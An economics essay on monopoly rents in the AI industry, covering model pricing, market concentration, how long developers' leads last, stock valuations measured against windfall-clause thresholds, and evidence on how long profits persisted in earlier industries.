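Older open-weight models also limit what a sole supplier of better models can charge, because they stay available even if every other developer goes out of business. Suppose a person does a task for $50, and an old open-weight model does it for $2 but leaves mistakes that cost $10 to correct. The sole supplier can then charge at most $12 for flawless work. It can charge close to the human wage only for tasks that open-weight models can't do at all, and it has to keep finding new tasks of this kind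 as those models improve.

A monopolist earns more if it can charge customers different prices. Suppose three customers value a task at $50, $20 and $8, and each run costs $2. The most profitable single price is $50, which brings a profit of $48 from one customer. If the company could charge each customer the full value, it would earn $72 and serve all three.

A company rarely knows these values, but it can offer plans that lead customers to reveal them. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, show that even when customers use AI for many kinds of task, the seller can often summarise each customer by one number, θ, which measures overall demand. The most profitable plan for a customer provides service up to the point where the cost of a little more quality equals

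θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ)

In this formula, *F*(θ) is the share of customers with demand below θ, and *f*(θ) is how common customers with demand θ are. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expression becomes 2θ − 1. A customer with θ of 0.75 gets a plan that would suit a customer with θ of 0.5, and customers below 0.5 get nothing. The seller makes the smaller plans worse than they need to be so that heavy users will not choose them.

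Low-priced competitors limit this kind of pricing but don't end it. When Bergemann and colleagues add competitors that sell at marginal cost, customers with low demand use the competitors' models and those with high demand buy only from the leader. The leader has to cut its prices to keep the customers in between, according to *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). In the same piece, Smolin says that developers mostly pay a plain price per token, which suggests AI companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. They may therefore have some pricing power they are not yet using.

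The AI company might not keep all the money, either. Wolfers suggests that Nvidia could raise the price of its chips and take most of the gains. Aussienomics replies that scarcity moves from chips to energy to data centres, so no single supplier could charge the whole economy high prices for long. That argument holds only if new suppliers can freely enter the market at every stage.

### Why the Coase conjecture fits AI poorly

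The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something lasting can end up competing with its own later sales. Suppose a company sells permanent copies of a program that cost nothing to make. Half its customers would pay up to $100 and the other half up to $40. The company would like to charge $100, but after selling to the first group it would gain by cutting the price to $40 for the second. Customers in the first group expect this, so they wait for the lower price.

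Some customers value the program at $100 but expect its price to fall to $40 in the next period. If they value a purchase then at 90% of the same purchase now, waiting is worth 0.9 × ($100 − $40), or $54, to them, so they will pay no more than $46 today. If price cuts come so often that the figure is 99%, they will pay at most $40.60. By the same reasoning, if some customers value the program at barely more than it costs to supply, the first price falls almost to marginal cost. This is the Coase conjecture. Soren Larson applies it to AI inference in an essay that MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI Economics* recommends to investors who wonder what would happen if one developer became a monopoly.

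Coase's argument that buyers will wait for a monopolist to cut its prices fits inference poorly, because customers use inference up as they buy it. An insurer settling a claim today can't wait until next year to buy an answer, and it will need another answer for tomorrow's claim. Coase also saw that a monopolist could avoid the problem by renting out its product instead of selling it, and charging by the token or by monthly subscription works much like renting. Expected price cuts would therefore put little pressure on a sole AI supplier's current prices.

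The conjecture fits better when the work AI does has lasting results. A bank that wants AI to rewrite its old software needs the work done only once, so it may wait a year if it expects the price to halve. Customers who expect cheaper models may also refuse to sign long contracts.

### Barriers that governments create

Governments could lengthen a company's lead by making it harder for rivals to enter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development at the frontier and stricter safety assessments, and OpenAI agreed. According to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), critics called such proposals a regulatory moat because large companies can meet strict rules more easily than small competitors and open-source projects can. Strict rules could have this effect even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

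A licence can have a large effect when a second supplier is only just profitable. In the earlier Cournot example, two companies earn $141 billion each above running costs, and a monopolist earns $400 billion. Suppose training costs each supplier $135 billion a year. Two companies can survive, and each keeps $6 billion. If a licence costs each another $10 billion a year, both lose $4 billion a year until one leaves, and the other keeps $255 billion. The licence has raised the industry's monopoly rent from $12 billion to $255 billion. The same licence would change little if the second company were comfortably profitable.

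Chip controls, by contrast, apply to only some countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose developers publish many of the open-weight models that limit what American companies can charge. If tighter controls increased those developers' delay from six months to a year, the temporary leader in the earlier example would make $300 billion from its lead instead of $150 billion. But the controls would not slow an American rival.

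Limits on the pace of development could help or hurt the leader. A cap on model capability would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. If companies could improve their models only by a certain amount each year, the leader would stay ahead by the same margin. Requiring companies to wait before using a new model to build the next one would weaken the feedback that a runaway lead depends on. Tadepalli thinks the evidence from Anthropic favours rules that restrict research computing power, which would constrain the biggest spenders first.

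A government that protected a single AI supplier might also control its prices, as many governments do with electricity networks. Goldstein and Salib oppose price controls for AI because they think controls would slow innovation. If the controls worked, the company would earn an ordinary return and a windfall trust would receive nothing, however long the monopoly lasted. Countries that import AI would have an especially strong reason to control prices, since the profits go abroad. Athey and Scott Morton warn that these countries would have to limit both kinds of fee, because a monopolist facing a cap on one would raise the other.

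## Prices, leads and profits in the AI market up to December 2026

AI has become far cheaper since 2020, but a falling price is a sign of shrinking monopoly rent only if it falls faster than the cost of supply. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $5 to supply, and a year later they sell for $1 and cost 50 cents. The price has fallen by 90%, but half of it is still profit. If customers now buy ten times as many tokens, the seller's total profit is unchanged. If the price had instead fallen to 60 cents, the margin would have dropped from 50% to 17%, and ten times the sales would bring in a fifth of the old profit.

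### How fast prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combined the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026 with 62 earlier price records and Epoch AI's data on how developers trained 3,237 models. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. By February 2025 Google was charging 10 cents, one six-hundredth as much, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model.

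Prices fell unevenly. Du estimates that they halved every 1.1 years among models that cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and every 1.5 years in a middle tier. Among flagship models, which cost more than $5, time explains only 3% of the variation in price. Du concludes that cheap models are turning into commodities while the best ones keep a premium.

Part of this result comes from sorting models by price. If OpenAI sold its best model for $4, the model would count as middle-tier, so the flagship tier's price can never fall below $5 however hard companies compete. The tiers are also inconsistent. The middle tier's price history includes GPT-4 at $30, although that tier is supposed to stop at $5.

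The price of a fixed level of performance is more informative. Epoch AI tracked it on six benchmarks and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, or by half about every ten weeks. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, which end in early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used old price lists from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and also found that the price of a given level of performance fell exponentially on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering.

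These series show how quickly a given capability loses its market value. They are less informative about profits at the frontier, because customers who want the best model switch whenever a better one is released.

### Whether costs or margins fell

Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in cost to a residual and -0.9% to graphics chips. The residual is what remains after subtracting the effect of the inputs that the study measures. It exceeds 100% because those inputs alone would have made AI slightly more expensive. Du interprets the residual as better software and model design.

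However, the data cover the prices companies charged for their models, not the cost of running them. A company that accepted a lower margin would raise the residual as much as one that made its software more efficient, so the split cannot show how much rent has disappeared. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives a different list of causes for a 40-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level output between 2023 and 2025, including better chips and a price war in which providers with spare capacity sold below marginal cost. Prices that low could rise again once the spare capacity filled up.

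According to Du, competition replaced technology as the main force on prices in May 2024. That month DeepSeek entered at 14 cents per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. The timing is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests. That value is valid only for a date chosen in advance, and Du tested many dates and picked the one with the strongest result. With the critical values econometricians normally use for such a search, the break narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. Even a clear break could have come from a new model design rather than from competition.

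The prices of open-weight models are a better guide to cost, because any hosting company can sell them and competition should keep margins small. For a given benchmark score, these prices have fallen more slowly than the lowest prices in the market as a whole. This suggests that part of the wider fall came from shrinking margins, at least for models that rivals had matched.

Anthropic, a company at the frontier, took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The ratio tripled in half a year, even though in April 2026 DeepSeek had released V4 Pro at a small fraction of the price of American models.

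In the third quarter the ratio fell to 1.72, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Price cuts explain only a little of the fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue. If customers had bought just as much without them, the ratio would have been 1.78. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice. If that cost about 40% more than capacity booked in advance, the extra cost would explain the rest of the decline. In that case, much of the margin Anthropic lost went to the owners of scarce chips and data centres, and only a little to customers.

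### How concentrated the market is

Du also measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four companies of equal size score 2,500. The index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of companies of equal size that would produce the same score, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%.

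The market still counts as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines, with a score of 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The guidelines have set the threshold at 1,800 since December 2023, as *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains. Du classifies the market as now only "moderately concentrated" by using a threshold of 2,500, which American regulators have abandoned.

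Du's market shares are rough estimates from proxies, because Du had no sales figures. If the proxies track usage more than revenue, they overstate the revenue shares of cheap suppliers. For example, if OpenAI had 34% of the tokens and another company had 13% at a tenth of OpenAI's price, that company's revenue would be less than 4% of OpenAI's.

Revenue from the third quarter of 2026 gives a rough check on the index value of 2,086. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter and OpenAI $10 billion. For an index based on revenue to be that low, the other suppliers would have needed at least $16 billion between them, even if each one's share was too small to affect the index. With only a few other suppliers of any size, they would have needed more. The comparison is imprecise because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of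 them (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

In Cournot's model, the index also predicts the average margin over running costs:

average margin = index / (10,000 × demand elasticity)

With the earlier elasticity of 1.5, the margin would have fallen from 30% to 14% in three years. Anthropic's actual margin appears to be several times higher. By Downing's figures, it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on computing power to serve customers, which left more than 80% of revenue. Some of that goes to the cloud partners that resell Claude, but probably not enough to bring the margin down to 14%. Either customers see the leading models as quite different, or they react much less to price than the example assumes.

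### How long leads last

The leading AI company's lead over the next now often lasts only weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 was about four months of progress ahead of the previous record. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In the earlier example, where a better model earns an extra $3 on each of 100 billion tasks a year, an eight-day lead would bring in an extra $6.6 billion.

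Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked the model third overall, but as a coding agent it scored in line with Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task. Cost per task is a better measure here than price per token, because a model with half the price per token costs the customer the same if it uses twice as many tokens.

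Both companies had been developing their models for months, so OpenAI did not need to copy Fable 5.2 in eight days. The tie shows that several developers are moving at about the same speed, and release dates largely determine when each is briefly ahead. It is weak evidence of how fast a company that had fallen behind could catch up.

The open-weight developers, which lagged by an average of four months in 2026, are a better test of that. The lag was similar in an earlier case. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in the third quarter of 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model, R1, in the first quarter of 2025.

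Revenue changes more slowly than the rankings. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects this to a period of lower quality in its models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's quarterly growth rose from 18% to almost 50%. Bloomberg, as Dina reports, credits new models, AI agents and "aggressive price cuts", which included the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July. Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion. The market was growing so quickly that falling behind for a few months slowed the company's growth without reducing its revenue.

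### What customers pay for the best models

On OpenRouter in March 2026, half of all models cost 27 cents or less per million input tokens, while Anthropic's averaged more than $3. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue the following quarter. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. They spent an average of $2.2 million each and together provided 74% of its revenue. A customer spending that much could pay an engineer to test cheaper models for a month at little extra cost, so ignorance of the alternatives is unlikely to explain why these customers pay Anthropic's higher prices.

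Du argues that high prices mostly reflect market power rather than high running costs, at least for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. When OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for o1, DeepSeek launched R1 at 55 cents. If reasoning were inherently expensive, Du says, no company could profitably sell it at that price.

This argument assumes that DeepSeek made money on R1 and that OpenAI could have run o1 as cheaply. Neither is certain. DeepSeek may have sold at a loss to win customers, and its models need less computing because they activate only about 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token. But a 96% discount is so large that some of the price difference was probably rent.

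The premium also came back with OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. In the second quarter of 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for it, about 23 times the average price of models without reasoning. This fits the view that each new model renews a company's profits, although o3 cost a third less than o1 had.

Prices may also cover part of the cost of training. Across 18 models, Du finds that models that cost 1% more to train were priced 0.43% higher. The figure falls to 0.13% when comparing only models from the same company, so the link may mostly reflect differences between companies. Anthropic's 80% margin after the cost of serving customers is similar to the 85% margin in the first section's example, all of which was quasi-rent.

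### What AI developers earn

The two largest independent developers have earned little or nothing after paying for research. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes those charges and share-based pay, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before. Its operating loss over the first nine months of the year was $1.26 billion.

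OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, because its costs rose by about $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. These costs include spending on unreleased models, so the loss does not mean that OpenAI loses money on each customer.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, or about 0.06% of a GWP of $120 trillion. Even if all of that were profit, the company would fall below the windfall function's first paying bracket. Its adjusted profit comes to $10 billion a year, which would have to grow 12-fold before Anthropic owed anything and 120-fold before it reached the 20% rate.

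Anthropic's accounts cannot show whether it has monopoly power, because the accounts of a company that reinvests everything look much the same whether it is spending monopoly profits or money that competition forces it to spend.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If its revenue stopped growing, the $70 billion would slightly exceed its revenue over those 12 months. Tully counts $630 billion in computing deals, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

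Contracts like these could make a future price war worse. In the Bertrand example, neither company would sell a task for less than its $2 running cost. But if a company has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, most of that $2 becomes a sunk cost, and selling at any price above the small remaining cost is better than leaving the chips idle. This hardly matters while computing power is scarce. If demand fell short of the computing power the developers had ordered, prices could drop well below what it now costs to run a model, unless the companies had enough useful research to use the spare chips for.

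### Where the large profits are

The chipmaker Nvidia already earns enough that it would owe money under the clause, though it has not signed one. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI over a similar quarter. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make.

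Nvidia's net profit over the last two quarters was $125 billion. That is more than 0.1% of annual gross world product (GWP), even though it covers only half a year and is after tax, while the clause counts profit before tax. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia's operating income would be $310 billion a year, or 0.26% of GWP, and it would owe about $1.9 billion under the clause.

So far these profits show little sign of fading. Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4% a year earlier, when its operating income was less than half as large. The company expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, its forecast revenue of $130 billion would still produce about $82 billion in operating income, partly because the quarter has an extra week.

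Nvidia is unlikely to be the only company in the first paying bracket. Alphabet, Microsoft and Apple each earned more than $100 billion after tax in their 2025 financial years, so their pre-tax profits are probably near or above the threshold. The clause would count these profits even though most of them come from advertising, software and phones. None of the four companies earns close to 1% of GWP. Nvidia's profits would have to be almost four times their current rate to reach that level.

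Rising valuations of AI developers complicate the comparison. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and raised the stake's recorded value by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That paper gain alone equals 42% of the profit at which the clause's first payments begin. Anthropic's rising value had the opposite effect on its own accounts, because it also raised the value of the convertible notes Anthropic had issued to investors. By Sacra's figures, this and similar changes added $94.3 billion to Anthropic's net loss over nine months. Under a clause that counted such items, a signatory could owe money on gains it had not received in cash, or make $200 billion from its business and owe nothing because of a charge like Anthropic's.

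### What the stock market expects

A company's share price reflects how much profit investors expect it to make, and they lose money if they are wrong. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). If investors want a return of 8% a year and expect the same profit every year forever, that value requires an annual profit of $140 billion. At that profit, a trust would collect 1% of the $20 billion above the lowest threshold, or $0.2 billion a year.

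Shareholders, however, receive only what is left after tax. At the US federal rate of 21%, a company must earn $177 billion before tax to have $140 billion left, which raises the payment to about $0.6 billion. The rest of this section ignores tax for simplicity.

The table shows ways other than level profits to justify the price, all at a return of 8%. GWP is $120 trillion in every row except the one with a delay, during which it grows by 4.6% a year.

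| Path of profit that justifies $1.75 trillion | Annual profit | Owed in the first year of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Level forever | $140 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Growing 5% a year forever | $53 billion at first | nothing |
| Level for ten years, then nothing | $261 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Level for five years, then nothing | $438 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Nothing for ten years, then level forever | $302 billion | $1.1 billion |
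| A 10% chance of level profit forever, otherwise nothing | $1.4 trillion if it succeeds | $50.8 billion if it succeeds |

If profits grow, investors need less profit at the start. But if profit grows by 5% a year and GWP by 4.6%, the company's share of GWP rises so slowly that it would take more than 200 years to reach the first bracket that requires a payment. If profits are delayed, they have to be larger to make up for the wait. They also have to be larger if they last only a short time, but even if they lasted just five years, the $438 billion needed each year would be far below 1% of GWP.

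Risk makes the largest difference. A share price is roughly an average over everything that might happen, and the windfall function takes a much larger share of a huge profit than of a moderate one. In the last row, the trust's expected income is $5.1 billion a year, about 25 times what it would collect from a company with the same market value that was certain to earn $140 billion. A valuation of $1.75 trillion is therefore compatible with a windfall, but only an unlikely one. A steady profit of 1% of GWP, starting now and lasting forever, would be worth $15 trillion, so the chance of such a profit implied by the valuation is at most 12%.

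That limit depends heavily on how long the windfall lasts. Suppose it starts in ten years, when 1% of GWP would be about $1.9 trillion. The chance of a windfall could be at most 16% if the profits lasted forever, but up to 50% if they lasted only five years. The share price limits the chance and length of a windfall only in combination, so we cannot tell from it whether investors expect a long monopoly with low probability or a short one with a much higher probability.

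Investors may also be discounting the largest profits because they expect a government to tax or seize them. The share price would then understate what the company might earn before the government acts. Investors who demand a higher return for the risk would need larger profits to justify the same share price. At 12% a year, the level profit in the first row would be $210 billion.

Professional forecasts for Anthropic are also far below the clause's main threshold. When investors valued the company at $965 billion earlier in the year, PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. If the higher margin goes with the lower revenue, gross profit is about $175 billion at either end of the range. The first paying bracket would start at about $150 billion by then, and Anthropic would still have to pay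 for research from that gross profit.

The share price has changed a good deal since the first day, and by 4 December it was about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That implies a company value of about $2.2 trillion. To justify that value, the company would need a constant profit of $174 billion a year, of which the trust would collect about $0.5 billion.

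## How long unusual profits lasted in earlier industries

Most economists who have measured how quickly companies' excess profits fade report persistence rates below 0.6. If AI profits faded that fast, a windfall would be nearly over within two years. But the same research finds that very profitable companies, on average, stop fading well before their profits become ordinary.

### How economists measure persistence

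The usual method starts with a company's profit rate, its profit after tax divided by its total assets, and subtracts the average rate for the whole economy. The difference is the company's excess profit. Economists then fit this equation to many years of data for each company:

excess profit this year = α + λ × excess profit last year + random shock

Here λ is the persistence rate, and α allows the company to settle at a level other than zero. That level is

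α / (1 − λ)

Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 4 percentage points, and a company earns 20 points more than the average. It can expect to earn 14 points more next year, then 11, then 9.5, and eventually 8. The half-life of one year applies only to the 12 points that fade. The earlier model of a windfall, in which profits shrink to nothing, is the special case where α is zero.

The economist Dennis Mueller began this line of research in 1977. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), he studied the 1,000 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences in their profits. The companies that stayed highly profitable had large market shares and sold products that differed from their rivals'.

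The first four rows of the table come from *Corporate Profitability and the Dynamics of Competition in Emerging Markets* (Glen, Lee and Singh, 2002), which collected estimates from many later studies, including Mueller (1990) and Waring (1996). The last two rows come from *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* (Gschwandtner, 2004), which followed large American manufacturers for up to 50 years.

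| Companies | Period | Average persistence rate | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 American (Mueller) | 1950–72 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 243 British | 1948–77 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 376 Japanese | 1964–82 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 12,986 American (Waring) | 1970–89 | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| 85 American survivors (Gschwandtner) | 1950–99 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| 72 American companies that disappeared (Gschwandtner) | within 1950–99 | 0.19 | 0.4 |

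Glen and colleagues estimate that in rich countries, an average of 46% of a company's unusual profits remain from one year to the next. If a company's profits started at $2.4 trillion and shrank at that rate, they would fall below 1% of gross world product within a year. A trust would collect $266 billion in total, only $15 billion more than the first year's payment.

The estimates depend heavily on how economists define profit. Mueller's book gave an average persistence rate of 0.49, compared with 0.18 in the 1990 study, although both covered 1950 to 1972. Gschwandtner points out that the book measured each company's profit relative to the rest of the economy, while the later study used each company's return on capital alone.

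### Profits that stop fading

Unusual profits can last for decades even when the persistence rate is low. Gschwandtner's *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (2004) divided the second half of the twentieth century into four overlapping periods. The next table follows the companies that ranked in the most profitable third at the start of each period. The percentages show how far their profit rates exceeded the norm for the economy.

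| Period | Excess profit at the start | Level at which it settled | Share of the excess that remained | Average persistence rate, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 39% | 15% | 38% | 0.22 |
| 1960–80 | 73% | 42% | 58% | 0.18 |
| 1970–90 | 95% | 43% | 45% | 0.02 |
| 1980–99 | 106% | 70% | 66% | 0.04 |

In the last period the persistence rate was 0.04, almost zero, yet the most profitable companies kept two-thirds of their advantage. Their profits varied from year to year around an average that stayed high. The low rate means only that after a company had an unusually good year by its own standards, its profits nearly always returned to their usual level the next year.

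A windfall trust can gain far more from profits settling at a higher level than from a longer half-life. In Gschwandtner's 50-year study, the most profitable third of the surviving companies started with profits 47% above the norm and settled at 35% above it, keeping about three-quarters of their excess. A company that earned $2.4 trillion in its first year and settled at three-quarters of that would owe $130 billion a year for as long as it stayed there. Among the companies that eventually disappeared, the most profitable third fell from 45% above the norm to 9%, keeping only a fifth of their excess. If the $2.4 trillion company settled at a fifth of its first-year profits, it would owe $3.6 billion a year.

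None of these manufacturers earned close to 1% of world output, and a profit that large would give rivals and governments much more reason to act. The studies also measure rates of return, while a windfall clause is based on profits in dollars. A growing company can earn more dollars every year even as its rate of return slowly declines.

### Failed firms and accounting rules

Many persistence studies include only companies that survived the whole period, which makes profits look more durable than they were. *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) avoids this by counting the companies that disappeared. It sorts listed American companies from 1971 to 2022 into fifths by profitability, after subtracting a charge for the cost of capital. Five years later, 33% of the companies in the top fifth were still there and 30% had left the data. The rest had dropped to a lower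 fifth.

If companies left the top fifth at a steady rate, about 80% would remain from one year to the next, which gives a half-life of 3.1 years. Leaving out the companies that disappeared raises the half-life to 4.6 years. These figures describe a company's place in a ranking, so they are not directly comparable with the persistence rates above. Some of the companies that disappeared had merged, and their buyers may have gone on earning the same profits.

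Frank and Gao found almost the same turnover after 2000, when 33% stayed in the top fifth and 32% disappeared. They use this to dispute the popular view that leading American companies have become entrenched. Companies were much more likely to stay large than to stay profitable, since 70% of those in the top fifth by assets were still there after five years. But Frank and Gao left out utilities, railways and telecoms companies because governments regulate them, and these industries are among the most similar to AI infrastructure.

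Other distortions make profits look less durable. Random errors in a company's accounts look like profits that vanish the next year, and short runs of data tend to lower the estimated persistence rate. Gschwandtner also had to drop companies whose profits showed no clear tendency to return to a stable level, which could have excluded some of those with the most persistent profits. Removing these companies and the extreme cases left 85 of the original 187 survivors, though the results for all 187 were similar.

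Researchers may also be more likely to publish a study if it finds that unusual profits persist. In *Successful in the Long Run*, Hirsch (2018) combined 36 papers and found signs of this bias. Hirsch describes the persistence reported in those papers as "mediocre".

Accounting rules distort measured returns most for companies that invest in knowledge. Suppose a software company makes a profit of $30 million on $100 million of recorded assets, a return of 30%. If it also owns $200 million of unrecorded software built through past research, its true return is closer to 10%. Ayyagari, Demirguc-Kunt and Maksimovic found in *The Rise of Star Firms* (2024) that correcting for this substantially narrows the gap in returns between top companies and the rest. An AI developer that treats training as a running cost could also look more profitable than it is, because its accounts would omit its most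 valuable asset.

### How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

A company can also lose most of an invention's value to buyers from the start, through lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much of the value innovators keep. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that innovation brings profits that last only until imitators catch up.

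Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings from their innovations. For example, if a new machine cut the cost of making a chair from $100 to $80, the chair would sell for $81.40, giving the inventor $1.40 of the $20 saving and buyers the rest. Nordhaus judged that these profits then shrank by about 20% a year, a persistence rate of 0.8, and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

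A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. At a discount rate of 10%, profits that shrink by a fifth every year are worth a third as much as profits that never shrink, so an initial share of 7% becomes 2.3% overall. The result would be 1.2% if profits halved every year and 7% if they never shrank. A permanent monopoly would therefore triple what innovators keep, but still leave everyone else with 93% of the value.

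Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

If AI developers kept 7% of the value of their technology, AI would have to create about $17 trillion of value a year, a seventh of gross world product (GWP), before their combined excess profit reached 1% of GWP. One company would have to earn all of that profit to reach the clause's 20% band. Some forecasts for AI go that high. But with profits shrinking by a fifth a year, the company would have to keep finding new sources of value to stay in that band.

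Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% is an average over every kind of innovation, including many that anyone could copy for free. A few innovators kept far more, and a windfall clause is meant for exceptional companies. The decay rate is also a judgement, so the study is weak evidence about how long profits last, but better evidence that most of the gains from innovation go to customers.

### What happens to medicine prices when patents expire

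Medicines are a good test of price competition because a generic drug is, for most patients, the same product as the original. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019), a US Food and Drug Administration study, examined medicines that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. It compared generic manufacturers' prices with the price of the original before generics arrived.

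| Number of generic manufacturers | Fall in price | Price if the original cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | $61 |
| 2 | 54% | $46 |
| 4 | 79% | $21 |
| 6 or more | more than 95% | less than $5 |

A pill in this example probably costs less than $5 to make, because manufacturers would not stay in a market where they lost money on every pill. Yet two generic manufacturers, with the original company also in the market, charge $46, far above the price in Bertrand's model. The price falls with each new competitor, as in Cournot's model, and it takes about six new competitors to remove nearly all of the margin.

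The number of competitors explains only part of the pattern. Medicines with large sales or simple chemistry attract more manufacturers and may also be cheaper to make. The figures also cover only generic prices. The original company often keeps some loyal customers at a higher price, so its profit per pill may fall less than the table suggests, even as it loses most of its sales.

A drug company can be the only seller of a medicine for a decade or more, then lose most of its sales within months when its patent expires on a known date. AI companies have no such patent, and rivals can work on matching a model from the day it appears. But matching a model is harder than making a generic drug. A generic manufacturer copies a known molecule, and American pharmacists can usually substitute its version without asking the doctor. An AI developer has to build a different model and persuade customers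 that it is good enough for their work.

AI developers also keep replacing their products. The closest equivalent would be a drug company that replaced every medicine with an improved version before the patent expired. Its old medicines would become cheap, as GPT-4-level models have, but its total profits could stay high as long as it kept improving its medicines and patients were willing to pay for the improvements. The drop of more than 95% is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to a model that isn't improved, but a poor guide to the profits of a company that keeps releasing better models.

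### Railways, telecoms and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six industries that needed enormous investment in infrastructure. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation), the companies that built the infrastructure kept little of the value it created, and most of it went to the industries that used the infrastructure.

American railways did well at first. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimated return of 15% a year on railway capital up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. That figure includes indirect returns, such as the gains to farmers who could now sell to distant cities, so the owners themselves earned less. As the network grew, capacity caught up with demand and margins shrank. By the mid-1890s, after a financial panic, companies that owned about a quarter of American track were bankrupt.

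In telecoms the collapse took only a few years. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and the industry lost roughly $2 trillion in stock-market value. Narayanan and Kapur say capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. That would mean capacity grew 5.7-fold every year, while the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that internet traffic was only about doubling. The figure probably describes what the fibre could have carried with the best equipment at both ends, since companies left most of it unused. Even so, supply clearly far exceeded demand. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002.

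A surplus of AI chips might not depress prices for as long as a surplus of fibre. Fibre can last for decades, and later owners who bought it cheaply could offer low prices and still make money. Chips lose most of their value within several years, so if developers stopped buying new ones, the surplus would shrink fairly quickly. The surviving companies could then raise prices.

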